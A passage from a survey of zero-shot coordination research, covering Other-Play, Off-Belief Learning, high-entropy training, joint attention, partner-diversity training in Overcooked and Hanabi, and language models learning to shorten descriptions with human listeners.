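The 20 board game club members who averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent also played with an Other-Play agent, and averaged 15.75. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 85% with the self-play agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so neither agent had easier decks. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three (p = 0.004). This is evidence that the method helps with people, but the study compared only one agent of each kind. The self-play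 agent also came from an earlier project, so relabelling may not account for the whole difference.

A designer has to list the symmetries in advance, and Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on them. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are swapped. Most Other-Play agents point out playable cards by number, but an agent could just as well use colour, and no symmetry turns one habit into the other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, paired Other-Play agents with one agent of each type. The Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with the agent that signalled by number and 4.05 with the one that signalled by colour. In a full grid of scores, failures of this kind would appear as groups of agents that work well within their group and badly outside it.

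Treutlein and colleagues found a problem that remains even when the list of symmetries is complete. In their game, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain a point when they match and lose one when they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. With no labels to go by, they have to choose at random in the first round, which earns nothing on average. If they happen to match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan wins the second round. If they miss, they choose at random again. Both plans therefore earn

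(1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0) = 0.5

on average. But a player who repeats and a player who switches always miss each other after a match, so together they average −0.5. Separate Other-Play runs learned both plans. Most people would presumably repeat what had just worked, but the Other-Play objective gives repeating no advantage.

### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play lets agents interpret a partner's moves in any way that still holds after relabelling. Off-Belief Learning restricts these interpretations by having the agent learn a policy π₁ on the assumption that a fixed policy π₀ chose every move so far and that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. At first, π₀ is completely random.

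For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues train the agent as follows:

1. They let π₀ play many games and train a "belief" network to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen. Since π₀ hints at random, the network learns only what hints literally say and what the visible cards rule out.
2. When a player acts during the training of π₁, the program draws a hand from the belief network and substitutes it for the real one.
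3. The program applies the action in this imagined game and lets the partner reply with the current π₁.
4. It then adjusts π₁ towards the actions with the best imagined results, counting the reward so far and the value expected from the player's next turn onwards.

Suppose again that your partner calls a single card in your hand red, and that it could be any of nine cards, only two of which would fit. You learn nothing more from a random partner's choice of hint, so the chance that the card fits stays at 2/9, and a level-1 agent will usually wait for more information.

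But level-1 agents do not themselves hint at random. They expect their partners to use the information, so they tend to give hints about cards that are useful soon. For level 2, Hu and colleagues put level 1 in the place of π₀ and repeat the procedure. If a level-1 partner were, say, ten times as likely to give this hint when the card fits as when it doesn't, the chance that it fits would be

(2 × 10) ÷ (2 × 10 + 7 × 1) ≈ 74%

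and playing the card would often be worth the risk. The hint now also means "play this". That meaning comes from a habit that every run should develop, because level 1 is the same in every run, whereas the codes of self-play agents come from accidents early in training.

Hu and colleagues invented the Cat and Dog game to show why the assumption about future moves matters. At level 1, Bob assumes Alice switched the light at random, so he learns nothing from it. But if she removes the wall, he will see the animal and guess correctly, so she gives up 5 points to remove it and they finish with 5. An older approach trains each level to play its best against the level below. At its first level, Alice expects Bob to act at random, which would average only (10 − 10 + 0.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.17 points even after he sees the animal, so she ends the game for 1 point.

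Off-Belief Learning has only one solution for a given π₀. Hu and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on π₀, which determines what the player believes about the hidden cards. On the turn before, it depends on π₀ and the values for the last turn, and so on back to the start. Ties don't create additional solutions, because the agents give equally good actions equal probability.

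The proof requires players to move in turn. A designer can put simultaneous moves in order and hide the first from the second player, but the resulting policy may not be good. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random. A lever that pays 1 would then seem worth 0.1, and the one that pays 0.9 would seem worth 0.09, so the second player would choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1. The first player would expect this and do the same, and they would average 0.11. Every run would reach this policy instead of settling on the 0.9 lever.

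In Hanabi, the results were much better. The table compares several methods by their average score with four kinds of partner. Clone Bot imitates how people played in 240,954 games on the website Board Game Arena, and the "simple hierarchy" is the older approach described above.

| Method | Other runs | Clone Bot | Agent that signals by number | Agent that signals by colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
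| Other-Play | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Simple hierarchy | 17.17 | 13.03 | 14.80 | 12.36 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1 shows that players can score nearly 21 points in Hanabi without conventions. It knew both the colour and number of more than 60% of the cards it played. Level 2 did better with every partner, but further levels improved scores little with Clone Bot and lowered them with the agent that signals by number. Each level adds interpretations that suit some partners better than others, and the method does not specify at which level to stop.

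Off-Belief Learning needs no list of symmetries, but it does need a simulator that can continue a game from an imagined position, a belief network for each level, and a sensible π₀. Errors build up from level to level. In Cat and Dog, separate runs began to disagree again at the higher levels because training rarely reached some situations. A growing gap between self-play and inter-seed scores at later levels is therefore a sign of this problem.

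### High-entropy training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that designers can often do without both the list of symmetries and the belief network. They changed a single number in an ordinary self-play algorithm. Such algorithms usually add a small bonus for varied behaviour, so that agents keep exploring:

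bonus = α × entropy, where entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all actions)

and p is the probability of each action. Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if all actions are equally likely. Forkel and colleagues made the coefficient α unusually large.

They explain the effect with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward in the table:

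| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **You choose B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **You choose C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents settle on A or B. They earn 2 with their copies but average 0 when paired with agents from separate runs. If a large bonus keeps the partner's choices nearly random, A and B are each worth (2 − 2 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33, while C is worth 1, so every agent comes to favour C. After training, Forkel and colleagues make each agent always take its most probable action, which removes the randomness and keeps the ranking. The agents then earn 1 with any partner trained this way. In this game, agents switched from A or B to C between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2.

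Forkel and colleagues prove that for a very general class of cooperative games, training has only one possible end point once α exceeds some threshold. Relabelling the game turns one end point into another, so if there is only one, every relabelling must leave it unchanged. This means nobody has to list the symmetries. The proof assumes that the agent stores separate probabilities for every possible history, which is impractical in large games, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered training with noisy steps, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in it. They still believe the result.

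In Hanabi, the method works very well for teams of agents from separate training runs. With three players, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased these teams' average score from 3.57 to 24.28. With five players and an α of 0.08, the average rose from 0.32 to 21.27.

The method fails when the best safe choice depends on a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues used a version of Cat and Dog in which removing the wall costs 8 points and leaving the game still earns 1. If Bob guesses correctly with probability p after seeing the animal, and otherwise guesses wrong, removing the wall is better only if

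20p − 10 − 8 > 1

so p has to exceed 0.95. When α is large enough to prevent private codes, Bob acts too randomly for that, and Alice learns to leave. When α is small enough for Bob to be reliable, the codes return. The lever game defeats this method too, because against a nearly random partner the odd lever seems to be the worst of the ten.

A designer can recognise this failure when self-play and inter-seed scores converge only when both are low. In Yōkai, they converged only once the agents had become too random to learn the game. Designers therefore have to search for the right α. Forkel and colleagues trained 40 two-player Hanabi agents with one type of network, four at each of ten α values. An agent of this type took more than 40 hours to train on one graphics processor, so the search would have taken over 1,600 hours. A single six-level agent trained by Off-Belief Learning took more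 than 240 hours.

### Joint attention

In some games, no option stands out to strangers. Suppose two players must pick the same one of five cards, and neither colour nor position can guide them. Without arbitrary conventions, they can only guess, and they match one time in five. People who can see each other would do better, since each could notice which card the other was looking at and they could settle on the same one.

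Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a method called MATE on this idea. An agent's neural network gives more weight to some parts of an image than to others, and its attention map records those weights. MATE agents train with Other-Play, so the partners see differently relabelled scenes. At every step, each also receives its partner's latest attention map, translated into its own version of the scene. The quantity that training reduces is

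L = L_game + λ × L_attention

where L_game falls as the score rises. L_attention is low when an agent attends to the objects its partner is about to attend to, and objects that the partner reaches sooner count for more. A detector supplies the positions of the objects, so agents gain nothing by staring at the same patch of background.

In the card game, MATE agents had seven steps to look around before choosing a card in private. They picked the same card 82% of the time with partners from other runs. Other-Play and high-entropy agents matched at about the chance rate of 20%, but they could not have done better, because without a partner's attention map they received no information from the partner before choosing. Agents that received the map but trained without L_attention are a more informative comparison, and they also stayed at chance. Agents trained with L_attention but no relabelling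 matched every time with their own partners but only at the chance rate with others, which means they had invented another private code.

Benintendi and colleagues also tested a foraging game in which two agents had to reach the same apple to collect it. With partners from other runs, MATE scored 0.446 and ordinary self-play 0.229. In the simple OvercookedV2 kitchen, where one cook demonstrates the recipe to the other, MATE scored 132 with partners from other runs, compared with 125 for high-entropy training, 117 for Other-Play and 104 for ordinary self-play. MATE's lead over high-entropy training is well within the margin of error. Centring each agent's view on its own position was a simpler change and had a larger effect, raising Other-Play's score from 47 in earlier experiments to 117.

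MATE requires the most in advance. The designer must know the symmetries and have an object detector for training, and the agents must be able to see each other's attention maps during play. Failure is easy to observe because the partners' maps stay on different objects. People have no attention map to send, though an eye tracker might provide a substitute. Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners, so it is unknown whether an agent could use a person's gaze or a person could understand the agent's map.

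### Do separate runs agree on what people would understand?

Researchers judge these methods mainly by how well agents from separate runs play together, hoping that whatever these agents agree on will also make sense to a person. Hu and colleagues took it as confirmation that agents' scores with partners from other runs and with Clone Bot both rose with each level of Off-Belief Learning.

Their own comparisons between methods are less encouraging. Other-Play scored more than four points higher than the simple hierarchy with partners from other runs, but more than four points lower with Clone Bot. Clone Bot is a pure imitator and only roughly approximates a human partner, but the same mismatch appears with the stronger human proxies built by Dizdarević and colleagues. High-entropy agents have a higher inter-seed score than the original version of Off-Belief Learning but do worse with those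 proxies.

Treutlein and colleagues show more directly that agents can agree in a way that means nothing to a person. To make Other-Play agents agree in the two-round lever game, they let every designer train up to 32 agents and keep the one whose games a shared neural network with random weights gave the highest value. They prove that an ideal form of this procedure achieves the highest score possible between designers who share no labels, and in experiments the chosen agents worked together almost perfectly. But a person who had never seen the network could not predict whether the agents would repeat or switch. Wolski and colleagues varied the program as well as the seed, which makes accidental agreement through shared code less likely but still doesn't test the agents with people.

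Researchers usually defend testing for agreement between training runs as only a first step. In 2020, Hu and colleagues called inter-seed cross-play a cheap proxy. They later came to regard a high score as necessary for playing well with people the agent has not met, and Chirra and colleagues still hold a similar view. The test takes none of participants' time and reliably exposes codes that arose by chance, which a stranger could not guess either.

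This is a sound rule of thumb, but "necessary" is a little strong. A robot that always gives way might suit people very well, even though two such robots would wait for each other in a doorway forever. Using the test too early can also rule out a useful idea. Hu and colleagues abandoned hierarchies of reasoning in 2020 because agents trained that way played badly with one another, yet the version in the 2021 experiments played better with Clone Bot than Other-Play did. It would be safer to test a few agents with middling inter-seed scores with people, along with the best ones.

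Such tests could also show how well inter-seed scores predict results with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check this directly. Its planned study would have 100 people play a game alone and with four types of agent, then compare the agents' ranking with people to their ranking in cross-play. In October 2026 the study had ethical approval but had not begun.

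## Training agents to work with and adapt to varied partners

Other-Play and similar methods try to stop agents from forming private signals. Another approach is to accept that partners have habits and train an agent with many partners, in the hope that it will learn to notice and adapt to a stranger's way of playing. Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked, so it is more about routes and the division of labour than about signals. However, several of the studies tested their agents with people.

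### Practising with an imitation of people

The most direct approach is to practise with a model of a person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, did this in three steps:

1. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and divided the records in half.
2. From each half they trained an imitator, a network that predicts a person's next action. They used one imitator for training and kept the other as a human proxy for tests.
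3. They trained a new agent by reinforcement learning, at first with its own copy and then more and more with the training imitator, which did not itself learn.

The imitators were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into something, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. They scored significantly more with the agent that had practised with the imitator than with a self-play agent or one from a population of agents that had learned together. People paired with it scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. In some kitchens, people scored more with it than with another person.

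Carroll and colleagues also informally describe how the agents behaved in Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a narrow loop. Self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go the same way round, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the imitator kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to follow the person's direction when carrying onions.

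The agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. The researchers suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy could not do. The imitator could not adapt either, so the agent never practised with a partner who was learning about it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared the paths of people and imitators in three kitchens and found that the imitators did not cover everything people did.

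### Practising with agents at different stages of skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoided the need for human games. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Save each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
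3. Stop these partners from learning, and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from the collection.

Partners trained from different seeds have different arbitrary habits, such as passing on the left or the right, and the early versions are clumsy. If the partners kept learning, they could adapt to the new agent, which would then have less reason to adapt to them.

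Including clumsy partners in training greatly improved the results. An agent that practised only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7 deliveries with a human proxy, compared with 10.6 for the full method. With an untrained partner, the averages were 1.0 and 8.6. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to cope with weak play, which is a different skill from reading a stranger's conventions.

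In the human study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. They delivered more soups with agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play than with agents trained by any of the other methods, and also preferred them. One of the other methods trained agents alongside a model that imitated people, but the researchers had only five human games per kitchen to build that model and had to divide them between training and testing. The study therefore shows that training with a varied collection of agents can work better than training with a poor imitation of people, but it doesn't show how the method would compare if the imitation were good.

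The records of play help explain the result. Fictitious Co-Play agents moved more than the other agents in all but one kitchen, which suggests they got in people's way less. One participant said that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". In kitchens with two pots, people and Fictitious Co-Play agents used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

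An agent trained this way can only prepare for habits that resemble those in its collection, and Strouse and colleagues warn that a complex game might need an unrealistically large collection. That may be one reason Fictitious Co-Play did poorly in the OvercookedV2 kitchens where partners must establish a signal during play.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might have to learn the same general ways of coordinating that people use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained an agent only with a copy of itself, but in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts, and kept the five standard kitchens out of training.

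Training in changing surroundings might prepare an agent for new partners, as a small game illustrates. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different goal squares. If the squares never move, a pair can learn "red goes up, blue goes down" without looking at each other, and another pair may learn the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every game, that rule fails, but an agent can still take the goal its partner isn't heading for. Agents trained on the changing version scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had not seen, where a perfect partner would have scored 0.955. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play could coordinate with new partners on the layout they trained on but failed when the squares moved.

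Eighty people then played Overcooked, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. They scored higher with Cross-Environment Cooperation agents than with Fictitious Co-Play agents, even though the former, unlike the latter, had not trained in the test kitchens. They scored highest with E3T agents, which had also trained in the test kitchens, through self-play with a partner whose moves were partly random.

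But people rated Cross-Environment Cooperation higher than E3T on qualities such as adapting to them and being enjoyable to play with, and it collided with them least often. The researchers report a significant difference from E3T's ratings only for a version that had extra practice in the test kitchen. They noticed that their agent got out of people's way even when doing so lost points, and suggest that adapting to a person with a poor plan can lower the score. As in Hanabi, ranking the agents by score gives a different result from ranking them by people's preferences.

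The extra practice raised scores with unfamiliar partners in the practised kitchen but lowered them in 100 other new kitchens. Some of the general benefit of changing kitchens probably has little to do with conventions. Gessler and colleagues had already closed much of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners by varying only the starting positions. An agent trained under constant change will seldom meet a situation it handles badly.

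### Varying both partners and kitchens

Agents trained across varied kitchen layouts still form arbitrary habits. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) put separately trained Cross-Environment Cooperation agents in the same corner of the Coordination Ring layout, each holding an onion. Some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

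Their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines the two kinds of variety. They train six agents by self-play in changing kitchens and save each at an early, a middle and a late stage. A new agent then practises with these 18 fixed partners, also in changing kitchens. As it plays, it has to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, and training maximizes

average score − λ × L_prediction

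where L_prediction is the average of −log(probability that the agent gave to what actually happened). Since the next moment depends partly on the partner's move, the agent can't predict well without anticipating its partner. Agents trained without the prediction task did worse with partners from other runs.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people each play one game with each of six agents, in one of the two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used. People scored significantly more with the new agent than with any other, including Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation. They also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way, so this time the highest-scoring agent was also the best rated. But Zhang and colleagues did not test E3T, which had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation in the earlier study, so it is unclear whether the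 new agent would outscore E3T with people.

Greater variety among partners does not seem to be enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents in each method's collection act in the same situation, with zero meaning identical behaviour. The collection for CoMeDi, a method designed to produce partners with different conventions, scored 0.43 and their own scored 0.30, yet people did better with Zhang and colleagues' agent.

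The agent adapts mainly to how skilled its partner is. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot, apparently expecting the partner to add the next one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. The researchers could also estimate how skilled human partners were from the agent's internal state, and the estimates loosely matched the experience people reported. They acknowledge that the agent tracks broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends.

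### Working out what a partner is doing

An agent can also infer a partner's habits explicitly. Suppose that partners in Coordination Ring go either clockwise or anticlockwise, and that the agent considers both types equally likely. It then sees its partner make two choices, each of which a clockwise partner makes 80% of the time and an anticlockwise partner 20% of the time. Each choice is four times as likely from a clockwise partner, so the odds become

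1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1

and the probability that the partner prefers to go clockwise is 16/17, or about 94%. The agent can now go the same way and avoid a collision.

This calculation can mislead in three ways. If the partner made the second choice only because the first had left no room to turn round, multiplying by four again counts the same evidence twice. A partner with no fixed preference can look like a committed clockwise partner after a few chance choices. Finally, a long history makes the agent slow to notice when the partner changes. After ten clockwise choices, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the partner would have to make ten anticlockwise choices to bring them back to even. Designers can reduce this last problem by giving older evidence less weight.

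*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) combines this kind of inference with a language model. The language model chooses the agent's job, such as chopping or washing up, while a separate program tracks the partner's probable job. If the program gives one job a high probability and the partner then does something unlikely for that job, the agent interrupts its own job and the language model plans again.

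They compared their agent with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent, in an open kitchen. Both identified the partner's job correctly in just under 80% of cases. But even when its estimate was correct, ProAgent chose or continued an incompatible job 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. ProAgent's main weakness was therefore in using its estimates. Replanning every ten steps produced almost the same score as the new agent with one group of partners, but took 43 replans per game instead of two.

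Goel and colleagues tested only artificial partners, and agents trained by reinforcement learning still outscored theirs in most settings. The language models they used, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest. Their tracking program also relies on a partner doing each job much as the agent would, so it might record a change of job when a person is only washing dishes in an unusual way.

### Learning from earlier games

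An agent that plays repeatedly with the same person can use their earlier games. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) started with 36 artificial partners and trained a companion for each one to play with it as well as possible. Each partner had hidden preferences. One might earn extra reward for standing still, and another might lose reward for picking up dishes.

They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It receives the records of five games between one of the partners and its companion, along with a situation from the game, and learns to predict what the companion would do in that situation. With a new partner, CooT starts with an empty record. It adds each game after the game ends and drops the oldest once there are more than five. The network doesn't change after training, so all the adaptation comes from the record.

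In the test with people, 36 participants each played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring, enough for an agent to learn from earlier games. HSP and MEP had practised with varied partners, and the plain imitator had learned to copy the companions without a record of earlier games.

| Agent | Mean score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adapting | Chosen as best partner |
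|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Plain imitator | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner, which is the clearest result. CooT also had a higher mean score than MEP, but this lead is less certain because CooT's mean has a margin of ±9.5. Participants rated CooT only slightly higher than MEP for adapting.

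The agents had ranked differently with artificial partners in the same kitchen, with HSP averaging 41.1, MEP 40.3, CooT 38.3 and the imitator 26.2. An experimenter relying on those scores would have picked HSP, which did worst with people.

Wang and colleagues also switched artificial partners without warning. CooT needed between one and six games to play as well with the new partner as it would have without the switch. It played worse when given more than five earlier games, which Wang and colleagues attribute to out-of-date information. This is the same difficulty as with the million-to-one odds above. If a human partner changed their mind, adapting over six games could take up most of a session.

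### Probing before following

Agents that practise only with partners of fixed habits learn to follow. That is a mistake when the partner would gladly have switched to something better. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train an agent that sometimes tries to lead:

1. They train many agents by self-play and group them according to how well they play with one another. Each group counts as one convention.
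2. They train followers with partners from only some of the groups, so each follower can adapt to some conventions but not to others.
3. They train the final agent with a mixture of followers and fixed agents.

The final agent does not know at first what kind of partner it has. It learns to try a more valuable convention and see whether the partner joins in.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the length of the encounter. Suppose that two players earn 10 points a round for matching on A, 6 for matching on B, and nothing for a mismatch. The partner starts with B, and there are 20 rounds. An agent that matches the partner from the first round earns 20 × 6 = 120. If it tries A for three rounds, it loses those rounds but then earns 17 × 10 = 170 if the partner switches, or 17 × 6 = 102 if it has to give in. With p as the chance that the partner switches, probing pays if

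170p + 102(1 − p) > 120

so p must be above about 0.26. In a game of six rounds, following earns 36, while probing earns at most 30, so probing never pays.

In a similar 20-round game, ConventionPlay agents tried for three to six rounds to persuade a partner to switch from the least valuable convention, when the partner was committed to it. Most other agents gave in after one to three rounds. Across three games in which some conventions were more valuable than others, ConventionPlay scored 10% to 50% higher with adaptive partners and up to 5% lower with fixed ones. When all conventions were equally valuable, it generally had no advantage over the best followers.

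Sriraman and colleagues tested only artificial partners. An agent that probes for several rounds may seem stubborn or confusing to a person, and the score does not measure the person's annoyance. The person might also prefer B for a good reason that the agent doesn't know.

### When both partners adapt

People adapt to their partners, so an adaptive agent has to adapt to someone who is also adapting to it. Suppose a person starts making tomato salad and the agent starts making lettuce salad. Next time, each switches to what the other made, so they make different salads again. If both keep switching, they will never make the same salad. They would have matched on the second attempt if one had switched and the other had not.

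Partners can also have the opposite problem, with each waiting for the other to choose. Sriraman and colleagues saw this in a manufacturing game, where pairs of adaptive agents kept putting off a decision until they ran out of time.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. NestRL therefore prepares an agent for partners who adapt in a particular, orderly way. In its version of Overcooked, the two cooks have to make one of three salads together without talking, and each must contribute an ingredient. Training has three levels:

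- **Level 0** agents follow fixed, hand-written plans, each for one recipe.
- **Level 1** agents train with level 0 agents, so they learn to find out which recipe their partner is making and to help with it.
- **Level 2** agents train with level 1 agents, so they learn to play with a partner who is adapting to them.

The agents at each level stop learning before the next level begins. This should prevent private signals, because a learning agent gains nothing by inventing a signal that its partner can't learn to read. Biswas and colleagues prove that such signals never emerge if level 0 has none and each learner finds a policy that plays perfectly with all its training partners. But they define a private signal as one that fails with every other good way of playing, so the proof does not rule out a signal that only some partners can read.

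The experiments support the general idea. Agents that learned in pairs succeeded in every game with their training partner, but in only 19% of games with partners from other runs. Some of these new pairings failed even when both agents had learned to make the same salad, so the agents were evidently relying on more than the choice of recipe. Agents from six versions of the nested training scored 5 to 28 percentage points lower with unfamiliar partners.

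Agents at each level also learned to play differently. When a level 1 agent played with a fixed partner, it committed to a recipe after its partner in about 86% of games. Level 2 agents, whose partners tended to wait like this, committed first in about 80% of games, and their partners usually followed. When some partners could make only certain recipes, level 2 agents would pick up one ingredient and hold it to see how their partner responded. Partners who could make a recipe with that ingredient fetched the matching one sooner. If the partner could not make it and the agent changed its plan, the pair still finished a salad only 21% of the time.

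Twenty-five people played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, an earlier agent that tries to identify what kind of partner it has. They completed 80% of games with NestRL and 52% with PACE. Their success rate rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. They also felt less hurried with NestRL and rated it more adaptive. This is good evidence that training an agent with adaptive partners helps, at least when three recipes are the only conventions to choose from. It doesn't show whether the agent or the person adapted, because an agent that commits early is also easy for a person to follow.

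### A steady style or an adaptive one

A designer can give an agent one clear, predictable style and let people adjust to it. This suits short encounters, in which the agent has little time to learn, and it spares people from adjusting to a partner who is also changing. The people who preferred the rule-following SmartBot in Hanabi apparently valued that predictability. But this approach fails with someone who can't or won't change, such as a player who has relied on the same Hanabi signals for years.

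Adaptation is more promising when the partners will meet many times, can see quickly whether they understood each other, and lose little by guessing wrong. A plausible compromise is for the agent to keep one plan during each game and reconsider it between games, so the person has something stable to respond to.

When things go wrong, the record of play often shows which kind of failure occurred:

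| Failure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The agent is too rigid | It keeps colliding until the person moves, or waits at its favourite pot while the person fills the other |
| The agent follows too readily | There are few collisions, but the agent joins in poor plans or drops a good one after a single odd move |
| The agent relies on old evidence | The person has changed jobs, and the agent keeps doing work that they are now doing too |
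| The agent probes for too long | It keeps departing from the person's plan, although the person has never followed it |
| Both change at once | The partners swap choices from game to game without matching |
| Both wait | Neither picks up an ingredient or commits to a recipe |

A rising score doesn't show which partner has learned. With an agent like CooT, an experimenter could find out by erasing the agent's record of earlier games halfway through a session, without telling the person. If the agent had learned that person's habits, the score should fall and then recover as the agent relearns them. If the score stays the same, the person has probably done most of the adapting.

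## Training language models to shorten and settle their descriptions

A language model can reread everything it has said to a partner, so it has the information it needs to shorten its descriptions. Models that haven't been trained to do this mostly don't do it without detailed instructions. In 2025, two groups of researchers trained models to shorten their descriptions unprompted, one using simulated reference games and the other using television scripts. Both succeeded to a useful degree, but neither tested whether the model adapts to a particular person.

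### When a short name is worth the risk

In *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2012), Frank and Goodman modelled a speaker who weighs up how a listener will interpret each possible word. Researchers call models of this kind rational speech act models. For a speaker who has met the listener before, the value of a description can be written as

utility = log(chance that this listener, with this history, picks the target) − cost × number of words

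Suppose that each word costs 0.05, and that the speaker can call a picture "dancer" or describe it in twelve words. With natural logarithms, the choice looks like this:

| Situation | Description | Chance of success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared history | One word | 0.40 | −0.92 − 0.05 = −0.97 |
| No shared history | Twelve words | 0.90 | −0.11 − 0.60 = −0.71 |
| After a success | One word | 0.95 | −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10 |
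| After a success | Twelve words | 0.97 | −0.03 − 0.60 = −0.63 |

The best option is the one closest to zero, so the speaker should start with twelve words and then switch to one. Any penalty between about 0.002 and 0.074 per word produces the same switch. Below that range the speaker never shortens the description, and above it the speaker starts with a single word that fails 60% of the time.

If a new listener takes over, the chance that "dancer" works drops back to about 0.40, and the long description is best again. The same formula therefore covers shortening with a familiar partner and starting afresh with a stranger, as long as the speaker's estimate depends on who is listening.

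*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) notes that language models lack the second term. Training on human ratings has, if anything, tended to make their answers longer.

### Learning from simulated games

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, put the missing pressure into training. They mainly used Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

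1. A speaker model and a listener model see the same four pictures. They play 20 turns in five blocks, and each picture is the target once per block.
2. On every turn the speaker, which can see the record of earlier turns, produces four descriptions of the target. The listener makes a separate guess from each.
3. The program adds one of the four descriptions to the record at random, along with the guess, and the game goes on.
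4. For each turn, the program finds the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It pairs this with every longer description and every one that failed.
5. Training makes the speaker more likely to produce the preferred description of each pair in that situation, and less likely to produce the other.

If the four descriptions are "man flying a red kite on the beach", "beach with red kite", "red kite" and "kite", and the listener gets only the last one wrong, the program ranks "red kite" above each of the other three.

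This rule does not penalize each word. Vaduguru and colleagues chose it because combining success and length in one number would have required searching through many possible formulas. It still behaves much like the utility above. Suppose the speaker produces both the one-word and the twelve-word description, and whether one succeeds is independent of whether the other does. Before any shared history, the rule ranks the single word higher whenever it works, which is 40% of the time. It ranks the twelve words higher when only they work, which is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. After a success, the figures are 95% and about 5%. Training therefore pushes the speaker towards the long description at first and the short one later.

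The researchers showed the listener the pictures again in a new order before each guess. Otherwise, it could have matched the new description to an old one in the record and copied the answer without looking at the pictures.

The speaker never saw a record of people forming conventions. But the original model's descriptions of tangrams did not tell the figures apart, so the researchers first trained its visual component on descriptions that people had written. They also trained the tangram listener on such descriptions. Before the game began, both models had therefore learned something about what people see in the figures.

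### What happened with human listeners

Vaduguru and colleagues then recruited 65 people for games with photographs and 60 for games with tangrams. Each person played the listener in two 20-turn games, one with the trained speaker and one with a comparison model, and saw the right answer after every guess.

| Change over the game with the trained speaker | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Length of descriptions | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
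| Success | up 15% or 16% | up 27% |
| Listeners' responses by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

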